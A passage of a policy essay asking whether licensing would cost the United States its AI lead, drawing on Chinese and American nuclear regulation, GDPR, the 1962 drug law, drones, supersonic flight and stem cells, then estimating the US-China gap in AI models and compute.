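That is just under 1 per cent of China's electricity and more than 2 per cent of America's. If the United States had added ten reactors a year for 20 years, they would now supply nearly half its electricity, and utilities would have had to close many working coal and gas plants to make room. Lighter rules might have made reactors cheap enough to justify those closures. But American reactors would have had to undercut existing plants, whereas Chinese reactors mostly had to meet new demand.

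Chinese companies repeat designs, too. They build reactors in batches of six to ten and use the same approach to design, licensing and construction each time, according to ANI's *China's Nuclear Capacity Rises 87% in a Decade* (2026). They take an average of six years to build a reactor, compared with nine worldwide. The main design is now the Hualong One. Ten are operating in China and abroad, and companies have approval for another 37, World Nuclear News' *China approves construction of eight more reactors* reports.

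### Technology from France and the United States

China bought the technology behind most of these designs. In the 1980s it imported a French reactor, the M310, for the Daya Bay plant near Hong Kong. Chinese companies at first did the construction work and made simple parts, and from about 2005 they also made complex, safety-critical parts. CGN, one of the large state companies, upgraded the French design into the CPR-1000, which had a standard construction time of 52 months. The French company Areva kept some of the intellectual property, so CGN needed its consent to sell the reactor abroad.

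The agreement with Westinghouse went further. China ordered four AP1000s for Sanmen and Haiyang, and Westinghouse agreed to transfer the technology during construction so that a Chinese state company could build later ones alone. China would also own the rights to any version above 1,350 megawatts. Its engineers produced a local copy, the CAP1000, and an enlarged version, the CAP1400 or Guohe One, with over 90 per cent Chinese components. Two of the reactors China approved in July are Guohe Ones.

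The AP1000 is also the design at Vogtle, so the two countries can be compared on roughly the same technology. Construction ran late in both. Westinghouse's schedule allowed under five years, but work at Sanmen began in 2009 and finished in 2018. By 2013 the estimated cost there had risen by 24 per cent, to $2,440 per kilowatt. Even if that figure had then doubled, Sanmen would have cost a third as much as Vogtle.

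This weakens the argument that safety features make reactors expensive, because a Chinese AP1000 has largely the same features as an American one. But the NRC could still have added cost through the way it supervised construction. It reviewed and approved nearly 200 licence amendments while Vogtle was being built and started up, according to *NRC Renews Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification Through 2066* (2026). Nobody has published what those amendments cost. In October 2026 the NRC added many of the changes to the certified design, so the next builder will not have to request them. Wages and experience also differed between the two countries. China had more than 20 other reactors under construction in 2011, while most of the workers at Vogtle had never built one.

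### China's nuclear regulator

China also has nuclear-style regulation. The National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA), founded in 1984, issues separate approvals for a plant's site, construction, fuel loading and operation, in that order. The environment ministry reviews the plant's environmental effects, and the State Council decides which projects go ahead. The NNSA worked closely with the NRC on the AP1000 reactor and adopted some rules similar to the NRC's.

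China's nuclear regulator, the NNSA, can review reactors much faster than its American counterpart, the NRC. The NNSA took 17 months to review the first CAP1400s, while the NRC took 7.3 years on average to issue a combined licence. A short review may mean either that the regulator is efficient or that it doesn't look very hard. After the CAP1400 review, the builders had to wait almost five more years to start construction, partly because the government wanted them to resolve problems with the AP1000's coolant pumps first.

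Within a week of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the State Council stopped approving new reactors. It ordered inspections of every plant and held back four approved reactors that had not started construction. Work continued on the 26 already being built. Approvals resumed in October 2012, after the State Council had adopted a new safety plan that fully incorporated international standards. The plan included an estimate of about $13 billion for improving 41 reactors. China approved no more CPR-1000s, although companies had expected to build 57, and turned to designs with stronger protection against accidents.

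During this 19-month halt in Chinese reactor approvals, the US regulator, the NRC, licensed reactors at Vogtle and V.C. Summer.

The limits on inland plants lasted much longer. Officials worried that an accident could pollute rivers and that cooling towers would use too much water in a drought. Developers had planned to start inland AP1000s in 2011, but these concerns delayed them for many years.

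China would probably have built much more nuclear capacity without these precautions. Before Fukushima, projections for 2020 had reached 70 to 80 GW. After the accident, the government set a target of 58 GW, and in April 2025 China had 56.9 GW, according to World Nuclear News' *Ten new reactors approved in China*. Even with the added caution, China built reactors much faster than any other country.

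It is less clear whether the NNSA could stop a project that the government badly wanted. The NNSA is part of the environment ministry, and the government also owns the companies that the NNSA regulates. In January 2011 the State Council's research office recommended making the NNSA an independent body with more authority. The office also warned that the NNSA had only 1,000 staff, paid them less than the industry did, and would need more than four times as many by 2020. In 2016 a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said that China's planned nuclear safety law should ensure the regulator's independence. Another IAEA team found significant progress in 2025 but said that staffing had to keep up with the industry.

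China has invited unusually many foreign inspections, and an IAEA team said in 2010 that its review gave it confidence in the regulatory system. China has had no nuclear incident above level 2 on the seven-level international scale. This record is good, but a much more dangerous fleet could also have avoided a serious accident by chance. Running 59 reactors for ten years gives 590 reactor-years. At the NRC's benchmark of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years, the fleet would be expected to have 0.06 such accidents in that time. A fleet ten times as dangerous would still have a 55 per cent chance of having none.

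### The study of Chinese costs

In a 2025 comment article in Nature, *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues compiled the construction costs of Chinese reactors. Those costs had halved by the early 2000s and have been largely stable since. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France.

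As Liu explained in the seminar, nobody outside the companies has audited accounts, so he used news reports, industry yearbooks, interviews and the environmental assessments builders must file. The data cover reactors in operation and some still under construction. He used the final cost of each plant where he could find it, which matters because the French-designed reactors at Taishan ended up about 70 per cent over their first budget. He then removed interest, assuming a rate of 3.5 per cent, and converted the result to 2020 dollars. If companies really paid 5 per cent, the overnight cost of a six-year project would be only about 4 per cent lower.

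Liu attributes most of the fall in costs to Chinese suppliers replacing foreign ones. Plant costs fell almost linearly as the share of Chinese content rose, and some Chinese-made parts cost half as much as imported ones. He found little sign that practice made building cheaper or faster overall. Construction companies became quicker at putting up the buildings, but the equipment grew more complicated and took longer to install.

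The link between Chinese content and lower costs is only a correlation. The share of Chinese content rose while companies were also repeating designs and building several units at one site, which could also have cut costs. The companies report the share themselves and regard a high one as an achievement. Costs in Pakistan give Liu's view some support. A Hualong One costs about $2,000 per kilowatt in China and twice that in Pakistan. The design is the same, so China's low costs seem to depend on suppliers and conditions at home.

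Liu and colleagues also credit regulation. A central system kept the rules stable and made it easier to use the same designs across the country. They do not measure how much this saved, but their explanation fits the American evidence that changing the rules during construction did the most damage. They advise other countries to strengthen regulation and domestic supply chains, which is very different from Scholl's view.

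### France and South Korea

France had many of the same advantages as China. It had a centralised regulator and tried hard to standardise its reactors, yet its costs at least doubled. Liu found that costs stayed fairly steady while France repeated a design and rose when it moved to a new one. Around the 1980s, France moved from the proven American design it had been using to a larger, more complicated national version. The desire for a French reactor probably explains part of the increase in costs, which American rules cannot explain.

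South Korea took a path more like China's, gradually replacing imported parts with local ones, and its utility's unaudited figures show costs falling. Liu says he cannot check them because he does not read Korean. Construction there slowed earlier this decade. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* attributes the slowdown to weaker political support, which made the programme's future uncertain.

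### Did American rules cause China's lead?

A comparison of four countries can rule out some simple explanations. A central regulator and standard designs do not guarantee low costs, because France had both. Requiring a regulator's approval does not prevent rapid construction, because Chinese builders need four approvals. But the countries also differ in wages, interest rates, demand, ownership and suppliers. There are more possible causes than countries, so several explanations will fit the facts equally well, and the comparison cannot show how many reactors the United States would have built under Chinese rules. The comparison of AP1000s is better evidence because the design is the same, but all the other differences remain.

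China's rapid expansion began with its own plans of 2005, and it has had the world's largest reactor construction programme since about 2007. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors almost 30 years before that, so it is unlikely that China simply took over from the United States. China did not need American customers either, since nearly all its reactors are in China.

The Westinghouse deal is the best support for premise 2. A company with plenty of orders at home might have refused to teach a future competitor to build its newest reactor, or at least charged more for it. If regulation was one reason Westinghouse had so few orders, then regulation indirectly helped China. This is plausible, but France sold China its technology in the 1980s, when France was building many reactors of its own. And without Westinghouse, China could have relied on its French-based designs, as it mostly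 does now.

American rules may therefore explain part of why the United States fell behind, as its construction records suggest, though they explain very little of why China went ahead. If the NRC had been more lenient, the gap in construction would probably be smaller, but China would still have had growing demand for electricity, cheap loans and reasons to burn less coal.

### What the United States has lost

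The clearest loss for the United States is the ability to build reactors. Engineers retire and factories close when no orders come, and by the time demand for electricity rose again, the country needed foreign help. The agreement with South Korea covers eight planned reactors, six AP1000s and two of a Korean design, the APR1400, according to World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026). American companies have also lost most of the export market, chiefly to Russia. Governments that worry about influence abroad may care more about this than about China's building at home, because a country that buys a reactor often depends on the seller for decades of fuel and maintenance.

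The United States will not keep its lead in fleet size without new construction or longer licences. Its reactors are almost 45 years old on average, slightly older than the average age at which reactors worldwide closed between 2021 and 2025.

However, little of China's large advantage over the United States in electricity, which Sacks considers important for AI, comes from nuclear power. In 2023 coal supplied 61 per cent of Chinese electricity, wind and solar together about 15 per cent, and nuclear 5 per cent.

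## Evidence from other regulated industries

The forecast that licensing would slow American AI needs support from industries other than nuclear power. Economists have studied rules on employment, privacy, pollution and drugs, and most of their studies measure whether companies innovated less at home than they would have without the rule. Scholl and Sacks also fear that a rival country will pull ahead, but either outcome can happen without the other. Foreign companies must follow a country's rules on sales if they sell there, but they can avoid its rules on research by doing their research elsewhere. A licence to release a model in the United States could cover Chinese models as well as American ones, but a licence to train one would bind only companies that train in the country.

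### French labour law

Once French companies have 50 employees, they must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen's *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* uses this threshold to estimate how such rules affect invention. It follows 182,347 companies, nearly all small or medium-sized, between 1994 and 2007 and counts their patents. Larger companies are generally more likely to have patents, but the share of companies with patents drops just below 50 employees.

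That drop could have other causes, so Aghion and colleagues also studied how exporters responded when foreign demand for their products grew. On average, a 10 per cent larger market led to about 1.1 per cent more patents. Companies with 45 to 49 employees responded far less, presumably because a successful new product would have pushed them over the threshold. In a model of the whole economy fitted to these results, the rules act like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7 per cent.

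The 5.7 per cent estimate depends on that model, and the sample leaves out the largest French companies. The regulation reduced incremental patents but not radical ones, because a company that is going to cross the threshold anyway wants an invention big enough to justify it. Studies of other labour laws have found different results. Aghion and colleagues cite one that compared countries and found that job protection reduced only radical innovation, and another that found more innovation in American states after they made it harder to dismiss workers.

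If AI rules had an effect of this size and China kept its pace, an eight-month American lead would last nearly 12 years. But AI bills with a compute threshold could create the same incentive to stay small. A company whose next model would slightly exceed 10²⁶ operations might keep it just under that limit. The leading developers can't stay at the frontier if they do that, so the threshold would mostly discourage the companies trying to catch up with them.

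### Europe's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in the European Union on 25 May 2018. It gives people the right to see and delete the data companies hold about them, and it requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using that data. It allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide revenue. It doesn't require companies to get a regulator's approval before they launch a product. The law covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based.

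*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47 per cent. The apps that disappeared had few users, so the missing new apps matter more. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total. Developers evidently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so by deterring marginal projects, the law also prevented some future hits. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

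Their study compares the period before the law with the period after it, because almost no apps were clearly outside the law's reach. A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) attributes most of the disappearances to Google, which had begun a large purge of outdated and low-quality apps. Its store lost 116,654 of them in a single day, more than a month before the law took effect. The total in Apple's store barely changed that spring. This is a convincing objection to the claim that the law removed a third of all apps. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the law reduced the number of new apps, since Janßen and colleagues found that new apps halved in Apple's store too. That fall began before May 2018, perhaps because developers were anticipating the law or because the app market was maturing.

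Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in 11 had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These are direct reports of harm, but they come from one country and only from developers still in business.

Investors also pulled back. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* compared young European technology companies with those in the United States and the rest of the world. After the regulation's rollout, European companies made fewer deals and raised less money, and the newest companies and those that relied on data did worst. The economist Garrett Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, puts the fall in the number of deals at 26 per cent. IAPP's *Academic report*, a news item from an association of privacy professionals, gives a 36 per cent fall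 in investment but a 50 per cent rise for start-ups working on privacy and security.

Some of the lost money was American. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compared industries that depend heavily on data with others, in Europe and the United States, between 2014 and 2019. In the data-dependent European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19 per cent in relative terms, and American investors led fewer rounds. This is closer to evidence that innovation moves abroad, but it doesn't show that the investors put the money into American companies instead.

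Johnson's review covers many more studies, most of which found harm to companies. In the British sectors that the data regulator watched most closely, 12 per cent fewer companies entered the market and 13 per cent more left. In the law's second year, European companies stored 26 per cent less data on Microsoft's cloud service and did 15 per cent less computing than if they had followed the American trend. The law was partly meant to reduce the use of personal data, so not all of that decline is a loss.

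The findings on innovation itself are mixed. In a survey of German companies, 35 per cent said data protection rules hampered their innovation and about 5 per cent said the rules helped. The same research found a shift from radical to incremental innovation, the opposite of what Aghion and colleagues found for labour law. Another study found 30 per cent more patents among IT service companies, but the estimate is very imprecise.

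A fair comparison is hard to make in all these studies, because the law applied across Europe at once and many American companies adopted its rules worldwide for simplicity. A comparison between Europe and the United States will therefore leave out any harm the law did to both. That matters less in a dispute about leadership, because only the difference between the two affects who is ahead.

### Why Europe lags behind

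In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the European Union that its digital rules had left it "late to the race" in AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, legal scholar Anu Bradford (2024) accepts that Europe lags but mostly blames a market still divided by national laws and languages, weaker capital markets, bankruptcy laws that are harsher on founders who fail, and a failure to attract as many talented immigrants.

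The timing supports her, since Google, Amazon and Facebook were already dominant before the GDPR took effect. But Europe had had a weaker data protection directive since 1995, so its internet companies were subject to some rules as they grew.

The investment figures allow a rough test. The think tank behind ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) blames the law for a 26 per cent fall in European venture investment relative to American. Over the past decade such investment has averaged 0.2 per cent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 per cent in the United States, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. If Europe's 0.2 per cent is what remained after a 26 per cent cut, it would otherwise have had

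0.2 / 0.74 = 0.27 per cent.

The law would then account for about a seventh of the gap. That share is probably too high, since the average includes years before the law took effect. Even by its critics' figure, the law did real damage but explains little of Europe's position. Europe is also a poor example of losing a lead, because its internet companies were never ahead of American ones.

### The American drug law of 1962

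Licensing AI would be much more like drug approval than like the GDPR. Until 1962, American companies only had to show the FDA that a drug was safe. Congress then also required proof that it worked, and gave the agency control over human trials and more time to decide. Companies introduced 233 new drugs in the five years up to 1961, then 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman blamed the 1962 law for the whole decline in new drugs. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, describes how he used figures from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs varied with measures of demand, such as spending on doctors. He then predicted how many would have appeared after 1962 without the law, and treated the whole shortfall as its effect. The FDA's head said in 1974 that the number of important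 new drugs had held steady. But Peltzman had found from expert ratings that fewer than 10 per cent of new drugs were ineffective even before the law, so it can't have removed mainly useless ones.

Peltzman's method wrongly counts anything else that reduced the supply of new drugs after 1962 as an effect of the law. Companies may have already made the easier discoveries. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and manufacturers, who might have become more cautious even without the law. Scientists had also developed better and more expensive safety tests, which companies would have used anyway to protect themselves from lawsuits.

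Grabowski and colleagues tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain, where companies had the same science and had also been through the thalidomide disaster. In 1963, Britain began to review the safety of drugs before sale, but it did not require proof that they worked until 1971. The table shows the number of new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar of research, with 1966–70 set at 100.

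| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

Over the 1960s, research productivity fell to about a sixth of its starting level in the United States and to about a third in Britain. The British fall suggests that much of the American decline had causes other than the American law. After Britain tightened its own rules in 1971, its productivity fell faster than America's, which is further evidence that approval rules make research less productive.

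Grabowski and colleagues conclude that the 1962 law raised the average cost of a new drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, and that it caused more than a third of the total increase. They chose assumptions that would keep the estimate low, such as attributing none of the British decline before 1971 to regulation. But they had British figures for only two years before the American law, and a comparison of two countries can't rule out that some other difference between them explains the result. Their large estimate is still more credible than Peltzman's.

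In Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, the economist David Henderson repeats an argument he made with Charles Hooper that the law addressed the wrong problem. Thalidomide worked but was unsafe, and the FDA could already reject unsafe drugs and had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law. Hooper and Henderson think the added requirement to prove effectiveness has led to deaths for six decades by preventing useful drugs. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake if it responded to a dangerous model by demanding proof of things unrelated to the danger.

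After the 1962 drug law, companies launched a growing share of American-discovered drugs in Britain first, and by the 1970s they were also doing more research overseas. Yet the United States later became the world's leading source of new drugs, with some of the strictest approval rules anywhere. It also had large public spending on medical research and the most profitable drug market. British and Swiss companies had to follow the FDA's rules too if they wanted to sell there, so American companies were at no particular disadvantage in their home market. The law probably left everyone with fewer drugs, but without causing the United States to lose the industry to another country.

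### China's drug regulator

China's drug industry supports Sacks's argument better, because it began to catch up after the government made its drug regulator faster. In 2015 about 22,000 applications were waiting for a decision, and companies could wait a year or more for permission to start a clinical trial. The government hired many more reviewers and gave priority to innovative drugs. From 2018 a company could begin a trial if the regulator had not objected within 60 working days. Western drug companies now buy the rights to many experimental drugs from Chinese companies.

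China's biotechnology industry also benefited from scientists returning from abroad and from a 2018 change that let companies list shares in Hong Kong before they had revenue. The regulatory reform made some rules stricter. In 2015 the regulator told companies to check the trial data behind more than 1,600 applications, and the companies withdrew most of those applications. China kept prior approval, as it did for reactors, and combined higher standards for evidence with quicker decisions. The case shows that a slow regulator can hold an industry back, and that a government can fix the delay without giving up prior approval.

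### Rules that prompt innovation

The Porter hypothesis, named after the economist Michael Porter, holds that well-designed environmental rules can push companies into innovations that offset some or all of the cost of compliance. A factory that has to cut its waste, for example, may find a process that also uses less raw material. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri extends this argument to AI, saying that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". That gives the standards too much credit, since both companies also received large subsidies and BYD had a strong battery business. Abiri also cites a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology.

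One of the best tests comes from Europe's carbon market, which makes large industrial plants pay for their emissions. Because the scheme covers only plants above a certain size, Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre could compare regulated companies with similar unregulated ones. In a 2016 paper, they found that the scheme increased low-carbon patents among regulated companies by as much as 10 per cent, without reducing their other patents.

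This supports a modest version of the hypothesis. The scheme produced more of the kind of invention it rewarded, just as investment in privacy start-ups rose after the GDPR. The finding does not show that the companies became more profitable overall. Unlike a licence, a carbon price also lets a company choose how to respond and start at once. Safety rules for AI might likewise produce better methods for monitoring and testing models. Those methods would help the American lead only if they also made the models more useful, or if customers preferred models that had passed the tests.

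### Drones

People who think regulation makes America lose whole industries often point to civilian drones. From 2007 the FAA did not let anyone fly a drone for business without its permission. It started granting exemptions case by case in 2014, and a general rule took effect only in August 2016. DJI, a company in Shenzhen, had released its first Phantom, a ready-to-fly consumer drone, in January 2013, and it dominated the world market by the time the rule took effect.

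But hobbyists, the main market for early consumer drones, didn't need the FAA's permission. Businesses did need permission, whether their drones were Chinese or American. DJI won largely on price and quality. It made much of the technology itself and was close to Shenzhen's suppliers of motors, batteries and phone components. 3D Robotics, the best-known American maker of consumer drones, launched its Solo in 2015 but could not match DJI's price cuts and stopped making drones the following year.

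France allowed commercial drone flights in 2012, four years before the American rule, and had a strong manufacturer, Parrot. Parrot also lost to DJI, and in early 2017 it announced plans to cut about a third of the jobs in its drone business. If slow permission to fly had been the main problem, Parrot should have done much better than 3D Robotics.

Flight rules more obviously harmed companies that wanted to use drones in new ways. When the FAA approved an Amazon delivery drone for outdoor tests in March 2015, Amazon told Congress that the model had become obsolete while the agency was considering it. The company was already testing newer ones abroad, and it made its first delivery to a customer in England in December 2016. Zipline, a Californian company, began delivering blood by drone in Rwanda that same year. Both are still American companies, so the ownership and much of the expertise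 stayed in the United States when testing moved abroad. AI developers replace their models even faster, so they would have the same problem as Amazon with any regulator that took a year to approve each one.

### Supersonic flight

Scholl's company, Boom, wants to build supersonic airliners. In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land in the United States. The ban limited speed rather than noise, so it applied even to aircraft that nobody on the ground could hear, and companies had little reason to work on quieter designs. In January 2025 Boom's test aircraft flew faster than sound over the Mojave Desert with special permission, and the company said that no sonic boom reached the ground. In June 2025 Trump ordered the FAA to lift the ban and replace it with a noise standard.

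The ban probably discouraged investment for decades, because it closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles. But Congress had already stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, two years before the ban. The British-French Concorde could fly over the Atlantic at full speed, yet only two airlines bought it, mainly because it used so much fuel. After it retired in 2003, no country had a supersonic airliner in service. The ban also applied to foreign aircraft, so it held back the technology without giving any rival the lead.

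The closest AI equivalent to the overland ban would be a fixed limit on compute that applied however safe a model was. A required level of safety would be more like a noise standard, and would reward developers for finding cheaper ways to meet it. But regulators can measure noise with a microphone, and they have no equally reliable way to measure a model's safety.

### Stem cells

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still work on new lines with private or state money. *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), by Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern, compares American research with research elsewhere before and after the decision, using scientific papers and their citations. Unlike most studies of regulation, it measures a country's position against its rivals.

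"Growing Stem Cells", a 2012 paper, estimates that after the United States limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research in 2001, American output fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, after which the United States recovered much of the lost ground. Researchers at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators led the recovery. Elite universities could find other money more easily than less wealthy institutions could, and researchers with foreign collaborators could work with partners whose governments had not imposed the limits.

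### Which rules do the most harm

Prior approval is associated with the largest measured effect on innovation. If licensing doubled the cost of each advance in AI, as the 1962 law roughly did for drugs, and budgets stayed the same, American developers would move at half their former pace. An eight-month lead would then last 16 months, whereas under a burden like that of French labour law it would last nearly 12 years. The FDA's average approval time rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, but companies also had to run more tests, and more of their drugs failed. A faster regulator could have shortened the wait, but companies would still have had to do most of the testing.

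Legal uncertainty does damage even when nobody needs a licence. One German developer told Janßen and colleagues that unclear law was one reason for removing several small apps. Johnson reports that foreign investors withdrew from European technology companies more than local investors did, possibly because they were less sure what the data law would cost. Uncertainty also hurt reactor builders when the NRC changed its rules during construction.

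Fixed compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. European companies in one survey spent an average of €1.1 million a year on privacy, a tiny expense for Google but more than a start-up with ten employees could afford. Several studies found that the data law hurt small companies most and that the market for website technology services became more concentrated. This partly supports Sacks's suspicion that large companies like regulation because it keeps competitors out. The burden on small companies is less of a threat to the American lead, because the companies that build frontier models can easily pay for compliance.

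A rival is most likely to benefit when a rule binds only domestic companies, as American export rules for satellites did. A licence requirement for training models would also bind only domestic companies, since Moonshot could keep training in Beijing without a licence. The stem-cell limits are the nearest parallel, because they also restricted research in one country while scientists elsewhere carried on. American scientists recovered within a few years, partly because the limits allowed other funding. A training licence would leave no such legal alternative at home, and even a two-year setback would be longer than the American lead in AI.

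## The American lead and the effect of export controls

In November 2026 the writer Dan Wang put the American lead in AI models at six to nine months, the same range Sacks gave in June. Wang also estimated that the United States had about seven times as much compute as China. Both figures appear in *America and China*, an article in the Hoover Institution publication Freedom Frequency. Other estimates from 2026 range from a couple of weeks to a year, partly because the lead varies by skill, but much of the spread comes from differences in how people measure it.

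### Measuring a lead in months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single index of ability. By that index, American companies developed every frontier model between 2023 and the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

To turn scores into months, an analyst looks for the date when American models reached a given Chinese model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came out on 6 November 2025 and scored 145.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.0 on 25 March that year, and OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 on 16 April. No American model had exactly Kimi's score, so the gap is between 6.7 months (counting from o3, which scored higher) and 7.4 months (counting from Gemini, which scored lower). A straight line between the two American models puts the gap at 7.1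 months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines through the scores.

The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gives Kimi a range of 142.8 to 147.0 and o3 a range of 144.5 to 148.8, so Kimi might have been as good as o3 or clearly worse than Gemini. The gap also depends on when it is measured. If a new Chinese model came out every four months and was five months behind at release, the lead would swing between five and nine months without either country gaining on the other.

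The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates the American lead by testing models. It works out each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solve which tasks. In April 2026 CAISI found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

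These scores, in per cent, show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest (public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 |
| Fixing software faults (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (unpublished) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Exploiting browser flaws (public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

The mathematics test is too easy to separate the models. The gap is much larger on the unpublished programming test than on the public one, perhaps because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished test.

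*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern when it compared open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones across 17 tests. The open models were eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so this is an indirect measure of the gap between countries. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at only four months.

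Studies also disagree on whether the gap is growing. *How far behind are open models?* found that it was smallest around January 2025 and had grown since, but the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the gap in hacking skills had shrunk. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI put the best open models four to seven months behind in 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, though the gap was somewhat longer for tasks with many steps.

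Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that worried Sacks in July, persuaded some people that China had caught up. It ranked behind only the two newest American models on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that this overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month American lead, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But when CAISI and AISI tested K3's ability to exploit browser flaws, it scored 32 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the American models gained the most dangerous level of control in 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 did so in none.

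Verdicts on Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, have been equally mixed. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported on 4 December that it had reached the level of an American model within 93 days, but it was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), put the American lead at 3 to 12 months, a range that covers most of these possibilities.

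The broader tests suggest an American lead of about six to nine months, but a lead of three or four months is plausible for some important skills. All these estimates compare released models, so the true lead is larger if American laboratories hold back their best models for longer than Chinese laboratories do.

### The lead in compute

The American lead in chips is much clearer. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. Chips give off heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the building can use. They found enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They also estimated, from Huawei's chip sales and each building's opening date, that about 113,000 of the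 company's Ascend chips were running there.

The Huawei Horinger site in China has about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The H100 is a chip from 2022 that analysts use as a common unit, and each of Huawei's better chips has about three-quarters of its computing power. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

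Comparing two sites exaggerates the gap between the countries, since China could spread its chips over more places. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips at another site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so 160,000 would equal roughly 80,000 H100s, about as much computing power as Horinger has now.

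Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* found that cloud providers do not publish the figure and apparently do not give it to the American government. Wang's seven-to-one ratio measures the capacity located in each country, so it may overstate the difference in the compute developers can use.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that total compute was the real American advantage, because a country needs chips to put AI to work as well as to train it. It also predicted that China would match American models during 2025, but this did not happen according to Epoch AI's index. The point about compute still bears on whether regulation would end American leadership, because a licensing rule might delay a model but would not reduce the number of chips in the country.

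### How much China copies

Chinese developers have learned from American research. Their leading models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and several early Chinese models followed the architecture of Llama, which Meta let people download. American researchers now also study the methods that DeepSeek publishes.

Evidence on distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, comes mainly from the American companies that object to it. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

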